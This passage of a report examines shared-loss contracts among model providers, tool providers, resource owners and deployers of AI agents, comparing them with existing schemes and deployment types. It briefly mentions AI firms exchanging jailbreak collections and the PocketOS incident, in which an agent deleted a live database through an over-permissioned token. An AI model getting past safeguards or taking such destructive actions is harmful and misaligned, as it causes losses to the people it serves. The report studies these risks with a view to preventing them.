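If the firms voted in proportion to their shares, the model provider could win a vote with the support of any one of the other three. The deployer, whose customers suffer most when the agent fails, could easily be outvoted.

Every participant in a construction alliance has a seat on the board, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, so the unanimity rule gives even the smallest a veto. Unanimity suits decisions on the target, the shares and new members. But if suspending a malfunctioning agent required unanimity, any one firm could keep it running, so the agreement lets the safety lead suspend the agent without a vote.

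No voting rule removes the model provider's advantage of size, because the provider can threaten to leave and the deployer may struggle to rebuild its agent on another model in 90 days. The deployer's best protection is to test a second provider's model in advance and keep it ready. The deployer would have to pay for this itself, since the model provider probably wouldn't vote to fund its own replacement from the joint account.

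### The nearest existing agreements

No published contract appears to combine all the main features of this one, with a model provider, a tool provider, a resource owner and a deployer sharing losses, waiving claims and investigating incidents together. Private contracts may exist. The published schemes each contain some of the parts:

| Scheme | Who takes part | What they share | What is missing |
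|---|---|---|---|
| "Shared" deal in Mayer Brown's guide | A client and a consultancy | Savings, and some of the cost of overruns | The model provider; pay for finding faults |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large AI companies | Information on serious risks | Money, a waiver, most deployers |
| Verifiable agent insurance (a proposal) | An agent provider and its users | Signed records of the agent's actions | Shared losses; joint investigation |
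| EU model clauses | A buyer and a supplier | Duties and information | A pool; the rest of the chain |

The financial terms of the deal in Mayer Brown's guide are the closest to those of the four-firm agreement. The guide recommends that the two sides define the starting level of performance, the data they will use to measure performance, and the events that would let them renegotiate the target. The four-firm agreement could use those definitions almost unchanged.

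The Frontier Model Forum's agreement comes closest on information sharing. Its member companies signed it in March 2025, and the forum has tested it with Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members can share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Recipients may use it only for the safety and security purposes listed in the agreement.

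The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and that this has helped them improve safety. The forum is describing its own work and gives no numbers. It plans to invite other AI companies to take part. But the agreement probably wouldn't have covered the fault behind the PocketOS deletion, which was a Railway token with too many permissions rather than a flaw in Claude.

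Under verifiable agent insurance, a provider would set aside a reserve and register promises, such as that its agent will never delete a live database. If records proved that the agent had broken a promise, software would pay the user a fixed sum from the reserve, which would avoid a long argument about fault. But the provider alone would pay, even if another firm could have prevented the loss more cheaply, and the user would get nothing for a loss that didn't involve a broken promise.

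The EU could eventually supply standard wording. The AI Act encourages the European Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reports that the office has not yet published any. It mentions two substitutes: model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law.

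Cloud companies also publish "shared responsibility" models, but the name is misleading here because the models only divide up the security work. The cloud company protects its data centres, the customer protects its own accounts and data, and neither pays for the other's mistakes.

### Deployments that resemble a construction project

A building has a known team, an agreed design, a large budget and a completion date. Some uses of AI agents have most of these features:

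| Deployment | Defined job | Firms known in advance | End date | Enough money to justify a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a hospital group's records to a new system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Processing invoices at a large manufacturer | Yes | Yes | No, but yearly review is easy | Usually |
| Updating bookings at a small travel agency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Browsing the web for consumers | No | No | No | No |

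Moving hospital records is the best fit for this kind of agreement. The hospital group would hire a few firms for perhaps 18 months and would negotiate the contract with them anyway. They could test the agent on copies of old records before it touched live ones, and use the error rate to set the target. At the end, an outside checker could compare a random sample of records in the old and new systems. The firms could hold back part of the pool for a year in case doctors found errors later.

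The model provider might still refuse to join. The hospital group could then sign with the consultancy, the software supplier and the hosting company, and treat the model as a purchased part, like steel on a building site. These three could test the model, limit what it could delete and keep backups, but they could not fix the model, and if it was at fault they would have to rely on the provider's standard terms.

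The manufacturer could use much the same agreement, with a yearly settlement instead of a final one. A pool makes sense for the travel agency only if HubSpot or OpenAI offers a standard version, because one lawyer's bill could exceed a year's losses. An agent that browses the web for consumers is the worst fit, since the firms could not sign up the owner of every site it might visit.
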